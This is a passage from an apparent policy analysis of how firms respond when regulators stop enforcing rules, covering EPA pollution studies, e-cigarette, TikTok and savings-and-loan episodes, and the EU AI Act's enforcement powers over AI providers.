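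Persico and Johnson compared counties with six or more sites on the Toxics Release Inventory, the EPA's register of facilities that release toxic chemicals, with counties that had one to five. Suppose that after the memo, average fine soot rose by 1.2 micrograms per cubic metre in the heavily industrial counties, from 7 to 8.2, and by 0.4 in the others, from 6 to 6.4. The estimated effect of the policy would be the difference between the two increases, 0.8 micrograms per cubic metre.

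Those figures are invented, but the real estimate was close to 0.8. In *Deregulation in a Time of Pandemic*, an early version of the study, Persico and Johnson (2020) used daily readings from 24 February to 25 April 2020. They found a relative rise of 0.82 micrograms after allowing for stay-at-home orders and for how far people travelled, measured with mobile phone data. In the published version, they put the relative rise in pollution at 11.8 per cent.

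The estimated percentage increase in pollution changed before publication. The early version gives the 0.82-microgram increase as 9 per cent in one place and 12 per cent in others. Reilly (2020), in *Study of emissions and virus deaths implicates EPA policy*, reported 13 per cent in July, and Grist reported 14 per cent about two months later. These differences are small, and all the estimates show an increase. The estimated health effects changed much more. In July the researchers linked the extra pollution to 39 per cent more COVID-19 cases and 19 per cent more deaths, and in the published version to 53 per cent more cases and 10.6 per cent more deaths.

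A difference-in-differences estimate depends on the assumption that both groups would have followed parallel paths without the policy. Persico and Johnson checked this against the same weeks of 2017, 2018 and 2019 and found that no such gap had opened between the two kinds of county. This rules out an ordinary seasonal pattern but not an effect of the pandemic, which was absent in all three years.

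This worried the reviewers at the first journal to which Persico sent the study. They suggested that plants might have polluted more because their staff were ill, and the journal rejected the paper. Persico then dropped every county that had reported a COVID-19 case before the memo and got similar results, according to Grist. Her test makes staff illness a less likely explanation, but it does less to rule out the effects of closures, changes in demand and the fall in traffic, which reached counties that had no cases yet. Traffic accounts for a larger share of pollution in some counties than in others, so the fall in traffic could have widened or narrowed the gap even if no factory changed its behavior. The controls for travel and stay-at-home orders presumably remove some of this distortion, but it is hard to know how much.

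The size of the health effects is another reason for caution. A rise of less than 1 microgram over a few weeks seems a small cause for 53 per cent more cases. Perhaps the epidemic was taking a different course in industrial counties. If so, other things that affect the air may have been changing differently there too.

Inspections also fell just as the memo came out. State and local agencies carry out about 98.5 per cent of the monitoring under the Clean Air Act, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Total National Reported Clean Air Act Compliance-Monitoring Activities Decreased Slightly During Coronavirus* (2021). Their on-site checks at the largest sources of air pollution fell by 25 per cent in the 2020 fiscal year. Some agencies temporarily stopped routine visits because of governors' orders or fears for inspectors' safety, and Bodine's memo had itself encouraged states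 to consider safety. Persico and Johnson's design therefore cannot separate firms' responses to the memo from their responses to the drop in inspections.

The Inspector General's figures suggest a better test. Compared with earlier years, total monitoring of large sources fell by 88 per cent in one place and rose by 234 per cent in another. If reduced monitoring caused the extra pollution, it should be concentrated where monitoring fell sharply, but if the announcement caused it, it should also appear where monitoring did not fall.

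The EPA rejected the findings. Its administrator, Andrew Wheeler, told reporters that the policy "did not allow for any increase in emissions at all", though he said later in July that he had not seen the study. Persico did not dispute his account of what the policy permitted. A spokesperson, Molly Block, told Grist that the research gave "no support" to the claim that the policy had increased pollution. She said the agency had opened more than 100 criminal cases and 460 civil ones between mid-March and the end of July. Those figures would be more informative alongside figures for the same months of 2019.

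A smaller study of the same policy adds little evidence. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Association of temporary Environmental Protection Agency regulation suspension with industrial economic viability*, compared two pairs of Californian counties and found that soot stayed at its usual level in the counties with oil refineries despite the lockdown. They suggest that refineries may have taken advantage of the policy, but with so few counties, a local change in the weather could have produced the same result.

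### Missing reports

The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative (EDGI), a network of researchers formed after the 2016 election to protect federal environmental data, counted missing pollution reports. American firms with permits to discharge into rivers and lakes must report what they release, often every month. *More Permission to Pollute*, by Nost, Breseman and colleagues, found that only 325 facilities told the EPA that COVID-19 had prevented them from submitting these reports for March and April 2020. About 16,550 facilities filed reports late or not at all, and together accounted for more than 350,000 reports.

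The memo must have affected well under 16,550 facilities, because only the excess over a normal spring can count as its effect. Nost and colleagues' longer record shows that the number of late and missing reports in spring 2020 was the fourth highest for those months in twenty years, and that one of the three previous years had been worse. Many of the facilities that reported late or not at all would probably have missed the deadline anyway. Some may also have met Bodine's terms without telling anyone, since she allowed firms to keep their own records when they could not practicably report. Nost and colleagues still lean towards the view that fifty firms used the exemption improperly for every one that used it properly, writing that industry took advantage of the policy, "if not formally".

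Bodine drew the opposite conclusion from the small number of formal claims. She said that industry did not appear to have used the policy widely and that routine monitoring had continued without much disruption. Nost and colleagues accept that few firms claimed the exemption, but plants carried out about 2,000 fewer smokestack tests in March and April 2020 than in the same months of 2019. That 40 per cent fall is hard to reconcile with her claim about monitoring. Again, the memo is only one possible reason for the fall, since testing often requires outside contractors to visit the plant.

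Reported breaches of water pollution limits fell from about 25,000 to 20,000. Plants may have discharged less because they were producing less, or fewer of them may have measured and reported their discharges. A regulator that stops enforcing reporting duties loses much of the evidence it needs to assess the effects of that decision.

### A month without federal inspectors

A US government shutdown in the winter of 2018–19 provides a test of how firms respond to reduced enforcement outside a pandemic. The EPA ran out of money and sent most of its staff home from 29 December to 27 January, leaving fewer than 1,000 of more than 14,000 at work. The chance of a federal inspection fell to almost nothing for those 30 days, though nobody had announced that firms could break the rules.

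Zhang, Li and Khanna (2025), in *Monitoring and Enforcement and Environmental Compliance*, studied what coal-fired power plants did in those 30 days. Their draft, *Firm Behavior under Unanticipated Change in Regulation* (2020), describes data on 204 plants. Few plants measure soot continuously, so the researchers used satellite readings of how hazy the air was within 3 kilometres of each one. The shutdown was nationwide and left no unaffected plants for comparison, so they compared each plant with itself on the same dates in the five previous winters. They also checked whether the two months before the EPA closed already differed from the same months in those earlier years.

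While the inspectors were away during the shutdown, haze around the plants was about 15 per cent higher than expected. Emissions of sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides did not change detectably. Sensors inside the smokestacks measure those gases continuously and kept working, whereas checking soot depends on visits and manual samples. Soot returned to its earlier level when the inspectors came back, according to The Invading Sea (2025).

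The data on gases make this study more convincing than the research on the memo. If the plants had burned more coal that winter, all three pollutants should have risen, but only soot, which nobody was measuring, did. Zhang and colleagues conclude that plants temporarily cut back on the equipment that filters soot, which costs money to run and can be turned down within a day. This fits the deterrence condition closely. Firms already knew that nobody would come to inspect them, so they did not need to see rivals go unpunished before responding.

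The study's main weakness is its reliance on haze, an indirect measure of soot that also depends on the weather, which the researchers could adjust for only imperfectly. It is also odd that the absence of federal staff mattered so much, since state and local agencies do nearly all the monitoring and a federal shutdown does not close them. Perhaps power companies fear the EPA more than their state regulators, in which case the EPA was deterring them even though it seldom visited. Or perhaps something else made the air hazier around coal plants that January. The study provides good evidence that firms respond to a sudden loss of monitoring, but less certain evidence about whose monitoring they care about.

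### When other firms hear of a penalty

If compliance weakens when a regulator is absent, a visible penalty should strengthen it, even at firms the regulator did not punish. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward tested this in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), a study of water pollution from American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a state fined a mill, the statewide violation rate fell by about two-thirds. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill, while warnings and other nonmonetary actions had no detectable effect.

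This matches the idea that firms revise their estimate of a regulator's willingness to enforce when they see it act. It also casts doubt on whether warning letters alone can keep an agency's threat credible. But states do not impose fines at random. A state that fines a mill may have a new governor or head of enforcement, and the mills may be reacting to that person rather than to the fine. The mills also measured their own discharges, so some of the improvement could be in what they reported rather than in what they discharged. Since most mills complied most of the time, a two-thirds cut removed fairly few violations.

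Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) uses a cleaner comparison. In 2009 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US regulator of workplace safety, began to issue press releases about employers whose penalties exceeded a cut-off of roughly 40,000 dollars. Employers just above the cut-off are probably much like those just below it, except for the publicity. The paper compares what inspectors later found at other workplaces near each group.

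After OSHA issued a press release about an employer's penalty, workplaces in the same industry within 5 kilometres of that employer had 73 per cent fewer violations than workplaces near an employer whose penalty fell just below the cut-off for a press release. Johnson estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve as much as one press release. Because both groups of workplaces were close to an employer with a large penalty, the difference comes from the publicity rather than the penalty. The study did not test publicity for small penalties, and a press release without a penalty might well have no effect. The effect was local, which suggests that managers pay most attention to trouble at firms they know.

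### Random inspections and inspectors' judgement

Regulators do not issue fines or press releases at random, but California's workplace safety agency randomly selects some firms in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), by David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, matched 409 of the inspected firms with 409 similar firms that the agency could have picked but did not. Injuries at the inspected firms fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent.

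Firms were chosen for inspection at random, so differences between them are unlikely to explain the result. It is less clear why inspections worked. An inspector can fine a firm, but can also point out an unguarded machine that nobody had noticed, which would reduce injuries even at a firm that did not fear penalties. The study also did not measure whether uninspected firms became more careful because others were inspected. It supports active inspection, but not the idea that having the power to inspect is enough.

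Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat to double the rate of inspections at a randomly chosen half of 960 industrial plants (*The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, 2018). The regulator could not choose where to send the extra inspections. The plants that received them complied only slightly more than the rest.

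The random inspections found fewer extreme polluters than the inspections the regulator chose. When officials decided where to go, they concentrated on the plants they suspected, visiting some as often as ten times a year and half of the plants less than once. Duflo and her co-authors modeled these choices and estimated, using a simulation, that an inspection the regulator assigned reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. The estimate applies to one regulator, which had some idea of where the worst offenders were.

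The result makes it harder to judge an agency by the breaches it ignores. The Gujarat regulator left many violators alone, and an auditor who insisted on equal treatment would have made it less effective. Defenders of enforcement discretion say it should work this way. But it worked in Gujarat because officials did act against the worst plants, which they could order to close, so the result does not support a regulator that declines to pursue anyone.

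### What firms remember

A penalty against one firm can deter others only if their managers hear about it. To find out whether they do, Dorothy Thornton, Neil Gunningham and Robert Kagan surveyed 233 American firms in several industries for *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior* (2005). For each industry, they picked a case in which a company had received a severe environmental penalty and asked managers at other companies whether they had heard of it.

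Only 42 per cent of respondents could identify the case, but 89 per cent could recall some enforcement action against another firm, and 63 per cent said they had done something about their own compliance after learning of one. Firms seem to have a general impression, based on half-remembered examples, that regulators punish people. The firm in the simple signalling example instead updates a probability after each event. When enforcement stops, a general impression probably fades more slowly than that firm's estimate, and a single new case may do less to restore it.

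Most of these firms were already complying, for reasons that included their reputation and their managers' sense of duty. Thornton and her co-authors concluded that news of a penalty mainly reassured them that they were not foolish to comply while others cheated, and reminded them to check their own procedures. If so, long disuse of a power could do harm even among firms that never considered breaking the rule, because they would no longer get that reassurance or reminder.

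The main weakness is that managers reported on themselves. Someone responsible for a firm's environmental record has good reason to say that it took action, and the researchers could not verify each claim. A survey of AI companies would face the same problem, probably more severely, since few firms would want to tell a researcher that they expect to escape punishment. The survey could reduce this bias by first asking managers which enforcement actions against competitors they could name and what they had changed afterwards, and then asking how likely they thought enforcement was. Researchers could check at least some of the answers against public records.

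### From factories to AI companies

Researchers could detect deterrence in these industries because hundreds of similar sites faced the same decision repeatedly. The most advanced AI models come from a few companies, and the breaches that matter most may be rare. If 30 providers each had a 1 in 30 chance of a serious breach in a given year, the chance of a year without any serious breach would be 36 per cent if a new power had no effect and 60 per cent if it halved the risk. One quiet year would therefore be very weak evidence of whether the power works, and several quiet years would not be much better evidence if the technology and the companies were changing in the meantime.

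The sanctions also differ. Apart from closures in Gujarat, this research covers inspections and fines, most of them small compared with the loss of a market. None of it measures what happens when a regulator gains a power to ban and doesn't use it. Predicting the effect of a recall power from this research requires assuming that firms respond to an unlikely but very large penalty much as they do to a likely, moderate one. Theories of drastic sanctions give reasons to doubt that assumption.

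The response of coal plants in January 2019 is easier to apply to AI. The plants kept down the gases that sensors were recording but let soot rise. Providers of the most advanced AI models similarly publish training summaries that anyone can check but assess risks privately. If they came to expect no enforcement, their risk assessments would probably suffer first. A regulator that judged compliance by the published summaries would miss this.

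The research on publicity is also relevant, though news travels faster in a small industry. Executives at rival AI companies would hear of a public fine within hours, so few should be unaware of a penalty. But they can only hear about what the regulator discloses. The Commission did not name the companies that received its first demands for information, which may have made those companies more cooperative. If Johnson's results carry over, it also lost much of the deterrent effect on other companies.

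The AI Act's bans on particular practices, such as inferring employees' emotions, are a better subject for this kind of research than its rules for advanced models. Many employers could break such a ban, and they are about as similar to one another as factories are. National authorities enforce the ban and are unlikely to all start at the same time. Researchers could compare employers in countries where inspections have begun with employers in countries where they have not, if they can find a way to detect banned systems without relying on employers' own reports.

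## Three bans that went unenforced in other industries

The United States has left a ban unenforced on a large scale at least three times: with insolvent savings and loan associations in the 1980s, with e-cigarettes from 2016, and with the video app TikTok in 2025. None of these was an experiment, and something other than the government's inaction could have caused each outcome. But the firms had far more at stake than those in the studies of factory inspections. Court records, audits and released letters also show in some detail what officials promised and what firms did next.

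### E-cigarettes

A company that wants to sell a new tobacco product in the United States first needs an order from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the Tobacco Control Act of 2009, the company must show that selling the product would be "appropriate for the protection of the public health", taking into account the smokers who might quit and the non-smokers who might start. The FDA has 180 days to decide. If a company sells a product without an order, the government can seize the product, ask a court to stop the sales or prosecute.

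The Act at first covered only cigarettes, the tobacco for making them, and smokeless tobacco. In May 2016 the FDA extended it to e-cigarettes, cigars and other products, about 25,000 in all, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland's opinion in *American Academy of Pediatrics v. Food and Drug Administration* (2019). The extension took effect on 8 August 2016, making the new products already on sale illegal.

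The FDA did not want to force the products off the market, so it gave manufacturers a grace period. Those that had to file a full application got two years to do so, and could keep selling for one more year while the agency considered it. The FDA set these limits because it had concluded that delaying enforcement indefinitely could expose young people to tobacco-related disease and death. In May 2017 it extended the deadlines by three months, which gave e-cigarette makers until 8 November 2018 to apply and until 8 November 2019 to win approval.

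Three months later, without asking for public comment, the FDA postponed the filing deadline to 2022 for most e-cigarettes and to 2021 for cigars. It also dropped the one-year limit, so a product could stay on sale until the agency ruled on it. This nonenforcement policy covered every product that had been on the market on 8 August 2016.

Few manufacturers applied. In July 2019 the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland described "a shockingly low rate of filings" and a "purposeful avoidance" of the law. Manufacturers answered that they had prepared as well as they could without formal instructions, and that small companies could not afford the tests. The FDA disagreed. It had published draft instructions for e-cigarettes in May 2016 and had authorised more than a thousand other tobacco products without the extra rules that manufacturers said they needed. Some companies broke even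 the policy's generous terms by launching products after the August 2016 cut-off. The FDA sent warning letters about several of these products, including liquids called "Cereal Treats Loopz" and "Heavy Custard Unicorn Cake".

Over the same period, teenagers took up e-cigarettes quickly. The National Youth Tobacco Survey, which federal agencies run in schools, counts students as current users if they used a product on at least one of the past 30 days. *Use of Electronic Cigarettes and Any Tobacco Product* (Cullen, Ambrose and colleagues) reports that current use among high school students rose by 78 per cent in one year, reversing a recent decline. *Tobacco Product Use and Associated Factors Among Middle and High School Students* (Wang, Gentzke and colleagues, 2019) reports a further rise the next year, though the survey had switched from paper to tablets, which may have slightly affected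 the answers. The later figures below come from *Tobacco Product Use Among Middle and High School Students*, on the 2020 survey, and from a report of the same name by Jamal, Park-Lee and Birdsey, on the 2024 survey.

| Year | High school students using e-cigarettes | Position of the approval rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 1.5% | Did not yet cover e-cigarettes |
| 2017 | 11.7% | In force, with applications due in 2018 |
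| 2018 | 20.8% | Applications put off to 2022 |
| 2019 | 27.5% | Delay in force until the court's ruling in May |
| 2020 | 19.6% | New court deadline set but not yet reached |
| 2023 | 10.0% | FDA refusing most flavoured products |
| 2024 | 7.8% | FDA refusing most flavoured products |

The American Academy of Pediatrics, several health charities and five doctors had sued the FDA in 2018. The agency argued that courts could not review its use of enforcement discretion. Judge Paul Grimm rejected this argument in May 2019. He accepted that the FDA could decline to pursue particular products, but held that this discretion did not extend to suspending the approval rule for whole industries for five years or more. The Act required the agency to rule on each application within 180 days, and Grimm thought this left it no room to put off the whole process. Manufacturers, he wrote, were enjoying "a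 holiday from meeting the obligations of the law". He also held that the delay in effect amended the Act, so the FDA should at least have asked for public comment first.

Grimm still had to decide what to do about products that had been on sale for years. The plaintiffs wanted manufacturers to apply within 120 days. The FDA warned that such a short deadline would abruptly remove most e-cigarettes from the market and might lead former smokers to return to cigarettes. Grimm gave manufacturers ten months, as the FDA had suggested, and allowed products with timely applications to stay on sale for up to a year during review. He later moved the deadline to 9 September 2020.

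The FDA then refused millions of products, most of them flavoured e-cigarettes, and has authorised 45, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). Manufacturers and customers adapted to each partial ban. In 2020 the agency concentrated its enforcement on flavoured cartridges, and high school students' use of flavoured disposable e-cigarettes rose tenfold. Some companies began selling synthetic nicotine, which they said the Act did not cover. Congress closed that gap in 2022 with a law that gave companies 30 days to apply and made any product without authorisation illegal after 90 days, even if its application was pending.

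For several years the FDA treated the 2019 ruling as a limit on its own powers. When a trade association asked it in 2022 to tolerate products with pending applications, it answered that permitting such sales was "outside of its statutory authority". In 2025, R.J. Reynolds and an Altria subsidiary announced that they would start selling products whose applications were still pending, and the FDA told Reynolds that this was illegal. As late as 6 May 2026, the FDA stated on its website that it had not adopted "a broad policy of enforcement discretion", as Regulatory Oversight's *New FDA Guidance Clarifies Enforcement Discretion Policy for Certain ENDS* (2026) points out.

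Two days later, the agency announced that it generally would not prioritise action against e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches with pending applications, once it had checked that the applications were complete enough to review. It would also publish a list of these products. The FDA (2026) said this was part of a strategy to focus on "the most deceptive and dangerous products". The policy surprised senior officials in the agency's own tobacco centre, according to the Associated Press' *FDA staff blindsided by move allowing more e-cigarettes and nicotine pouches* (2026). In March, the centre's acting director, Bret Koplow, had publicly opposed such a list because it might help companies sell products that no scientist had reviewed.

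The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids and other groups sued the FDA in July 2026, with much the same arguments as before. A maker of flavoured liquids has asked to join the case on the FDA's side because a reversal could push its products off the shelves, according to Law360's *Vape Co. Eyes Intervention In FDA E-Cigarette Suit*. Stricter enforcement has also been challenged in court. A federal appeals court held that the FDA's repeated refusals of flavoured e-cigarettes amounted to a rule, which it should have put out for public comment, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Tells FDA To 'Rethink' Rule Behind E-Cig Rejection*.

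The dates do not fit well with the 2017 delay having caused the rise in teenage vaping. Students answered the 2018 survey before the original filing deadline of 8 November 2018, so the e-cigarettes they were using could have been on sale even without the delay. When the 2019 survey ran, from February to May, the original timetable would have required only products without timely applications to come off the market. Cullen and colleagues attribute the first year's rise to e-cigarettes shaped like a USB stick, such as JUUL, which are easy to hide, high in nicotine and sold in flavours that teenagers like.

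The delay may still have contributed. A company that expects to sell freely for five years has more reason to spend money on winning new customers than one that faces a review next year, and Grimm thought the extra time had arguably let manufacturers get young people addicted. The survey cannot separate this effect from JUUL's popularity. It also cannot show that the court's order caused the later fall, since use had dropped by almost eight percentage points before any application was due. The evidence that the delay affected applications is much stronger. Companies had little reason to pay for an application years before the deadline, and most did not.

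### TikTok

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that made it illegal for app stores and hosting companies to distribute, update or maintain TikTok in the United States unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold it. The law took effect on 19 January 2025, two days after the Supreme Court upheld it. A company that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of up to 5,000 dollars for each American user who gets, keeps or updates the app as a result. TikTok had about 170 million American users. 9to5Mac reported that one shareholder feared his company could face "hundreds of billions of dollars in liability" for choosing to carry the app.

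On 19 January, the day before he became president, Donald Trump publicly promised that companies would face no liability for keeping TikTok running. On his first day in office he ordered the Attorney General not to enforce the law for 75 days, and to write to each company saying that it had not broken the law.

Companies responded to the same promise in different ways. TikTok shut itself down on the evening of 18 January but came back for existing users the next day, so the companies that ran its servers must have been willing to rely on Trump's promise. Apple and Google removed the app from their stores and did not restore it until 13 February, after receiving letters from the Attorney General. AppleInsider's *DOJ lack of TikTok ban enforcement* notes that Apple restored the app because of that assurance, not because distributing it had become legal.

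The assurances grew stronger over time. The Department of Justice first promised Google that it would take no action over anything the company did between 19 January and 5 April. In a later letter, the Department quoted that promise and added that it was "irrevocably relinquishing" any claims over TikTok for the same period. After Trump extended the pause in April, the Department wrote that Google "has committed no violation of the Act" and could continue providing services to TikTok. At least ten companies received such letters, among them Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, according to a list Lawfare published.

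Attorney General Pam Bondi justified the letters by saying the president had determined that the ban would interfere with his constitutional duties over national security and foreign affairs, according to the ABA Journal's *AG Bondi cited this justification for Trump's power to ignore TikTok ban*. An analysis in Lawfare called the letters' claims "astonishing in their breadth". The letters were not public until July 2025, when the government released them under freedom of information law. It had earlier answered a request for them by saying it could find "no records", according to Tan (2025), *AG/DOJ Letters Implementing Executive Order 14166 Application of PAFACA Act to TikTok*.

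For a year, Trump kept extending the pause. In September 2025 he declared that a planned sale would satisfy the law, and in January 2026 ByteDance transferred most of TikTok's American business to a joint venture with Oracle and other investors. ByteDance kept a stake just under the 20 per cent at which the law would still have treated TikTok as foreign-controlled. It had therefore done roughly what Congress wanted, a year late, without the government penalising anyone.

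This episode is a rare test of deterrence because Congress left the penalty unchanged while the assurances changed. Apple and Google stayed out after Trump's public promise, and for more than three weeks after his executive order, but came back once they had assurances addressed to them. The statutory penalty had deterred both companies even though the president had ordered his government not to enforce it.

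The deterrence condition explains why. A president can withdraw an executive order at any time, and the usual time limit for federal civil penalties is five years, which is longer than a presidential term. If a company might owe 200 billion dollars, even a one in a thousand chance of having to pay has an expected cost of 200 million dollars. Neither Apple nor Google was likely to earn nearly that much from carrying one app for a few weeks. A letter that gives up the government's claims reduces the chance of having to pay much more than a promise not to enforce the law for 75 days, although a later government might argue that the Attorney General had no power to give them up.

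The delay has possible explanations other than fear of the penalty. Apple and Google may have wanted to be seen obeying a law that the Supreme Court had just upheld. If that were their only motive, they should have kept the app out of their stores until ByteDance sold it, but the letters may have satisfied this motive too. A company's lawyers can rely on an official opinion that it has broken no law, even if other lawyers think the opinion is wrong. Ordinary caution in the first weeks of a new government may also explain part of the delay.

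Even an enormous penalty does not deter everyone. The hosting companies faced penalties calculated the same way as Apple's and Google's, yet they had TikTok running again before Trump took office. They may have had more to lose, since TikTok was a large customer for some of them, or they may have had private assurances by then. ByteDance let the deadline pass without selling.

### Savings and loan associations

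Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took deposits and lent the money to home buyers. Their federal regulator, the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, set minimum capital requirements and could close insolvent thrifts. Capital is the amount by which a lender's assets exceed what it owes. A government fund, the Federal Savings and Loan Insurance Corporation (FSLIC), repaid the depositors of failed thrifts.

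Interest rates rose sharply in the late 1970s and early 1980s. Thrifts had to pay much higher rates to keep their depositors, while still earning low fixed rates on mortgages that ran for decades. Those mortgages were now worth far less than the thrifts' books showed. If the Bank Board had valued them at market prices, it would have had to declare a large part of the industry insolvent.

The regulator let many of these thrifts stay open and did not enforce its existing capital standards. It also accepted accounting methods that made thrifts look healthier than ordinary rules would have. Officials hoped that interest rates would fall and the thrifts would recover. They also had few alternatives, because closing a thrift meant paying its depositors and FSLIC did not have enough money to pay them all. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L Insurance Mess* suggests that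 senior officials also kept these losses off the fund's books to protect their own reputations and careers.

By the end of 1986, 468 thrifts with assets of $126 billion were insolvent by ordinary accounting standards, according to Brumbaugh (1989). Nearly 600 of the industry's roughly 4,000 thrifts had failed since 1980.

The owners of an insolvent lender that stays open have good reason to gamble. Suppose a thrift owes its depositors 100 million dollars and its assets are worth 95 million. If the regulator closes it, the owners get nothing and the insurance fund loses 5 million. If it stays open, it can make an investment with an even chance of gaining 10 million or losing 12 million, which loses 1 million on average. If the investment succeeds, the assets are worth 105 million and the owners have 5 million. If it fails, the assets are worth 83 million and the owners still have nothing,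 because they are not liable for the thrift's debts. The gamble is therefore worth 2.5 million on average to the owners, while the insurance fund's average loss rises from 5 million to 8.5 million.

The owners of a healthy thrift would turn down the same investment. If its assets were worth 112 million, their stake would already be worth 12 million. The gamble would leave them with either 22 million or nothing, an average of 11 million. Minimum capital standards work partly by ensuring that owners have something to lose.

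Depositors would normally stop such a gamble by withdrawing their money, but government insurance gave them little reason to. An insolvent thrift could attract more deposits by offering higher interest, and healthy thrifts had to match those rates. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L Insurance Mess* concludes that the delay distorted managers' attitudes to risk and reduced the profits of the thrifts that survived.

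The losses kept growing. GAO's *Budgetary Implications of the Savings and Loan Crisis*, testimony by Congress's auditor in October 1988, reported that insolvent thrifts still open had lost about 8.7 billion dollars so far that year. Some of those losses came from loans that had gone bad earlier. The industry as a whole lost 7.5 billion, so the solvent thrifts together made a profit of about 1.2 billion.

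Congress ended the forbearance in August 1989. It abolished the Bank Board and FSLIC and created the Resolution Trust Corporation to close insolvent thrifts and sell their assets. The new agency had closed 747 thrifts by the time it shut in 1995, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Resolution Trust Corporation*. In 1991 Congress required bank regulators to act as a bank's capital falls.

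The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated the present-value cost of resolving the whole crisis at $215 billion. The delay caused only part of this, since many thrifts were deep in debt before it began. A 1991 CBO staff memorandum, *The Cost of Forbearance During the Thrift Crisis*, compared the actual cost of resolving 1,130 thrifts between 1980 and 1990 with the projected cost of acting promptly, and attributed a substantial share of the actual cost to forbearance.

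That method probably overstates the cost of waiting, because it counts only thrifts that failed. Others recovered when interest rates fell, which spared the fund the cost of closing them. *How Much Did Capital Forbearance Add to the Cost of the S&L Insurance Mess* tries to account for possible recoveries, and finds that the cost of delay between 1985 and 1989 rose on average but not in every year. Thrifts also took new risks because Congress had given them wider freedom to lend, and many of their loans failed when property prices fell in Texas and neighbouring states. A stricter regulator would have faced some of the same losses.

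Deterrence could not have solved the problem either. The owners of an insolvent thrift have already lost everything that closure would take from them, so a regulator would have struggled to deter them from gambling even if everyone believed its threats. It could stop them only by closing the thrift, much as officials could stop some of Braithwaite's defiant owners only by closing their nursing homes.

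### Who relied on nonenforcement

The government communicated its inaction differently in each case, and different people came to depend on it.

| | E-cigarettes | TikTok | Savings and loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| How firms knew | A published policy covering a class of products | A public promise, then letters to individual companies | Regulators' practice, helped by lenient accounting |
| Who relied on it | Manufacturers, shops and people who vape | App stores, hosting companies and TikTok's users | Owners of insolvent lenders |
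| What made it hard to reverse | Sudden removal might have sent former smokers back to cigarettes | The Attorney General had given up claims over past conduct | The insurance fund could not afford to close so many lenders |
| How it ended | A court struck down the 2017 delay, and the FDA adopted a new policy in 2026 | ByteDance sold most of the American business | Congress created a new agency and paid for the closures |

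E-cigarette makers accepted a published policy that Apple and Google would probably have found inadequate. The FDA's 2017 policy included a standard notice that it did not bind the agency. The companies probably acted differently because they had different amounts to gain. A vape company that obeyed the approval rule would have had to stop selling its main product, so it had a strong reason to rely on a promise that the FDA might withdraw. Apple and Google, by contrast, were risking enormous penalties to distribute another company's app.

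AI companies could divide in the same way. A developer whose own model is at risk has much to gain from treating a regulator's inaction as permission. A cloud provider or app store that carries hundreds of products can drop one with little loss, so it may respond to a threat that the developer ignores. A regulator that doubts it can influence a large developer might have more success putting pressure on these intermediaries, if the law gives it power over them.

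Delay made each policy harder to reverse, but for different reasons. More people became dependent on e-cigarettes, and the FDA then cited their needs when it asked for a longer deadline. Insolvent thrifts ran up losses, which made them more expensive to close. Apple and Google could have removed TikTok again in a day, as they had in January 2025, so the main difficulty was legal, because each new letter covered a longer period of conduct that the government had said it would never punish.

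The three histories support the idea that silence alone becomes de facto permission less than the word "unenforced" might suggest. The government told e-cigarette makers and app stores that it would not act, and Apple and Google wanted more than a general announcement before they relied on it. Regulators came closest to silence with the thrifts, but an insolvent lender had reason to gamble whether or not it thought the Bank Board approved. R.J. Reynolds and Altria's subsidiary announced sales that the FDA regarded as illegal before a published policy addressed their products in 2026. They seem to have been testing the regulator's resolve more than relying on its silence, although by then they had seen for years how the FDA treated unapproved products, and many of their competitors' products were on sale without permission.

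## The European Union's AI bans and its power to recall models

EU officials have made AI companies no promise of nonenforcement like those American officials made to vape makers and app stores. The EU's first AI bans applied for eighteen months before regulators had the AI Act's powers to enforce them, and by early December 2026 the Commission had held its power to recall models for only four months. Most of the lack of enforcement so far is due to the Act's timetable, so it is weak evidence of how willing regulators are to act.

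### Powers over practices and powers over models

Article 5 of the AI Act originally banned eight practices. The Future of Privacy Forum lists them as scraping faces, reading emotions at work or school, harmful manipulation, exploiting people's vulnerabilities, social scoring, predicting whether a particular person will commit a crime, categorizing people by their biometric data, and real-time biometric identification for the police. Several bans have exceptions. A company that breaks a ban can be fined up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

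The percentage becomes the higher figure once turnover passes 500 million euros, so a company with a turnover of 10 billion could have to pay up to 700 million. For small and medium-sized companies, Article 99 sets the maximum at the lower of the two figures.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), which amended the Act in July, gives the AI Office the same powers over the systems it supervises as national authorities have over others. The Office can inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding, impose recurring penalties until a company complies, and withdraw or recall a system.

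Cornelißen sets out the four other articles that give the Commission its powers over general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information, and Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and demand access to it. Article 93 lets it request a recall or milder measures. Article 101 lets it fine providers, including those that refuse access or give incomplete answers. For a large company, the maximum fine is less than half the maximum for breaking Article 5.

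The Commission needs an evaluation before it can ask a provider to reduce a risk. The AI Office may evaluate a model if the information it has gathered is not enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. So even a regulator that intended to use these powers would start by asking questions, and might need months to move past that stage.

### When enforcement could begin

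Published accounts disagree about when regulators could first enforce Article 5. The Future of Privacy Forum gives 2 August 2025. *Application of the AI Act*, a timeline from the Belgian telecoms regulator BIPT, also lists governance and penalties under that date. But the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) states that the rules on enforcing the bans "will only apply as from 2 August 2026".

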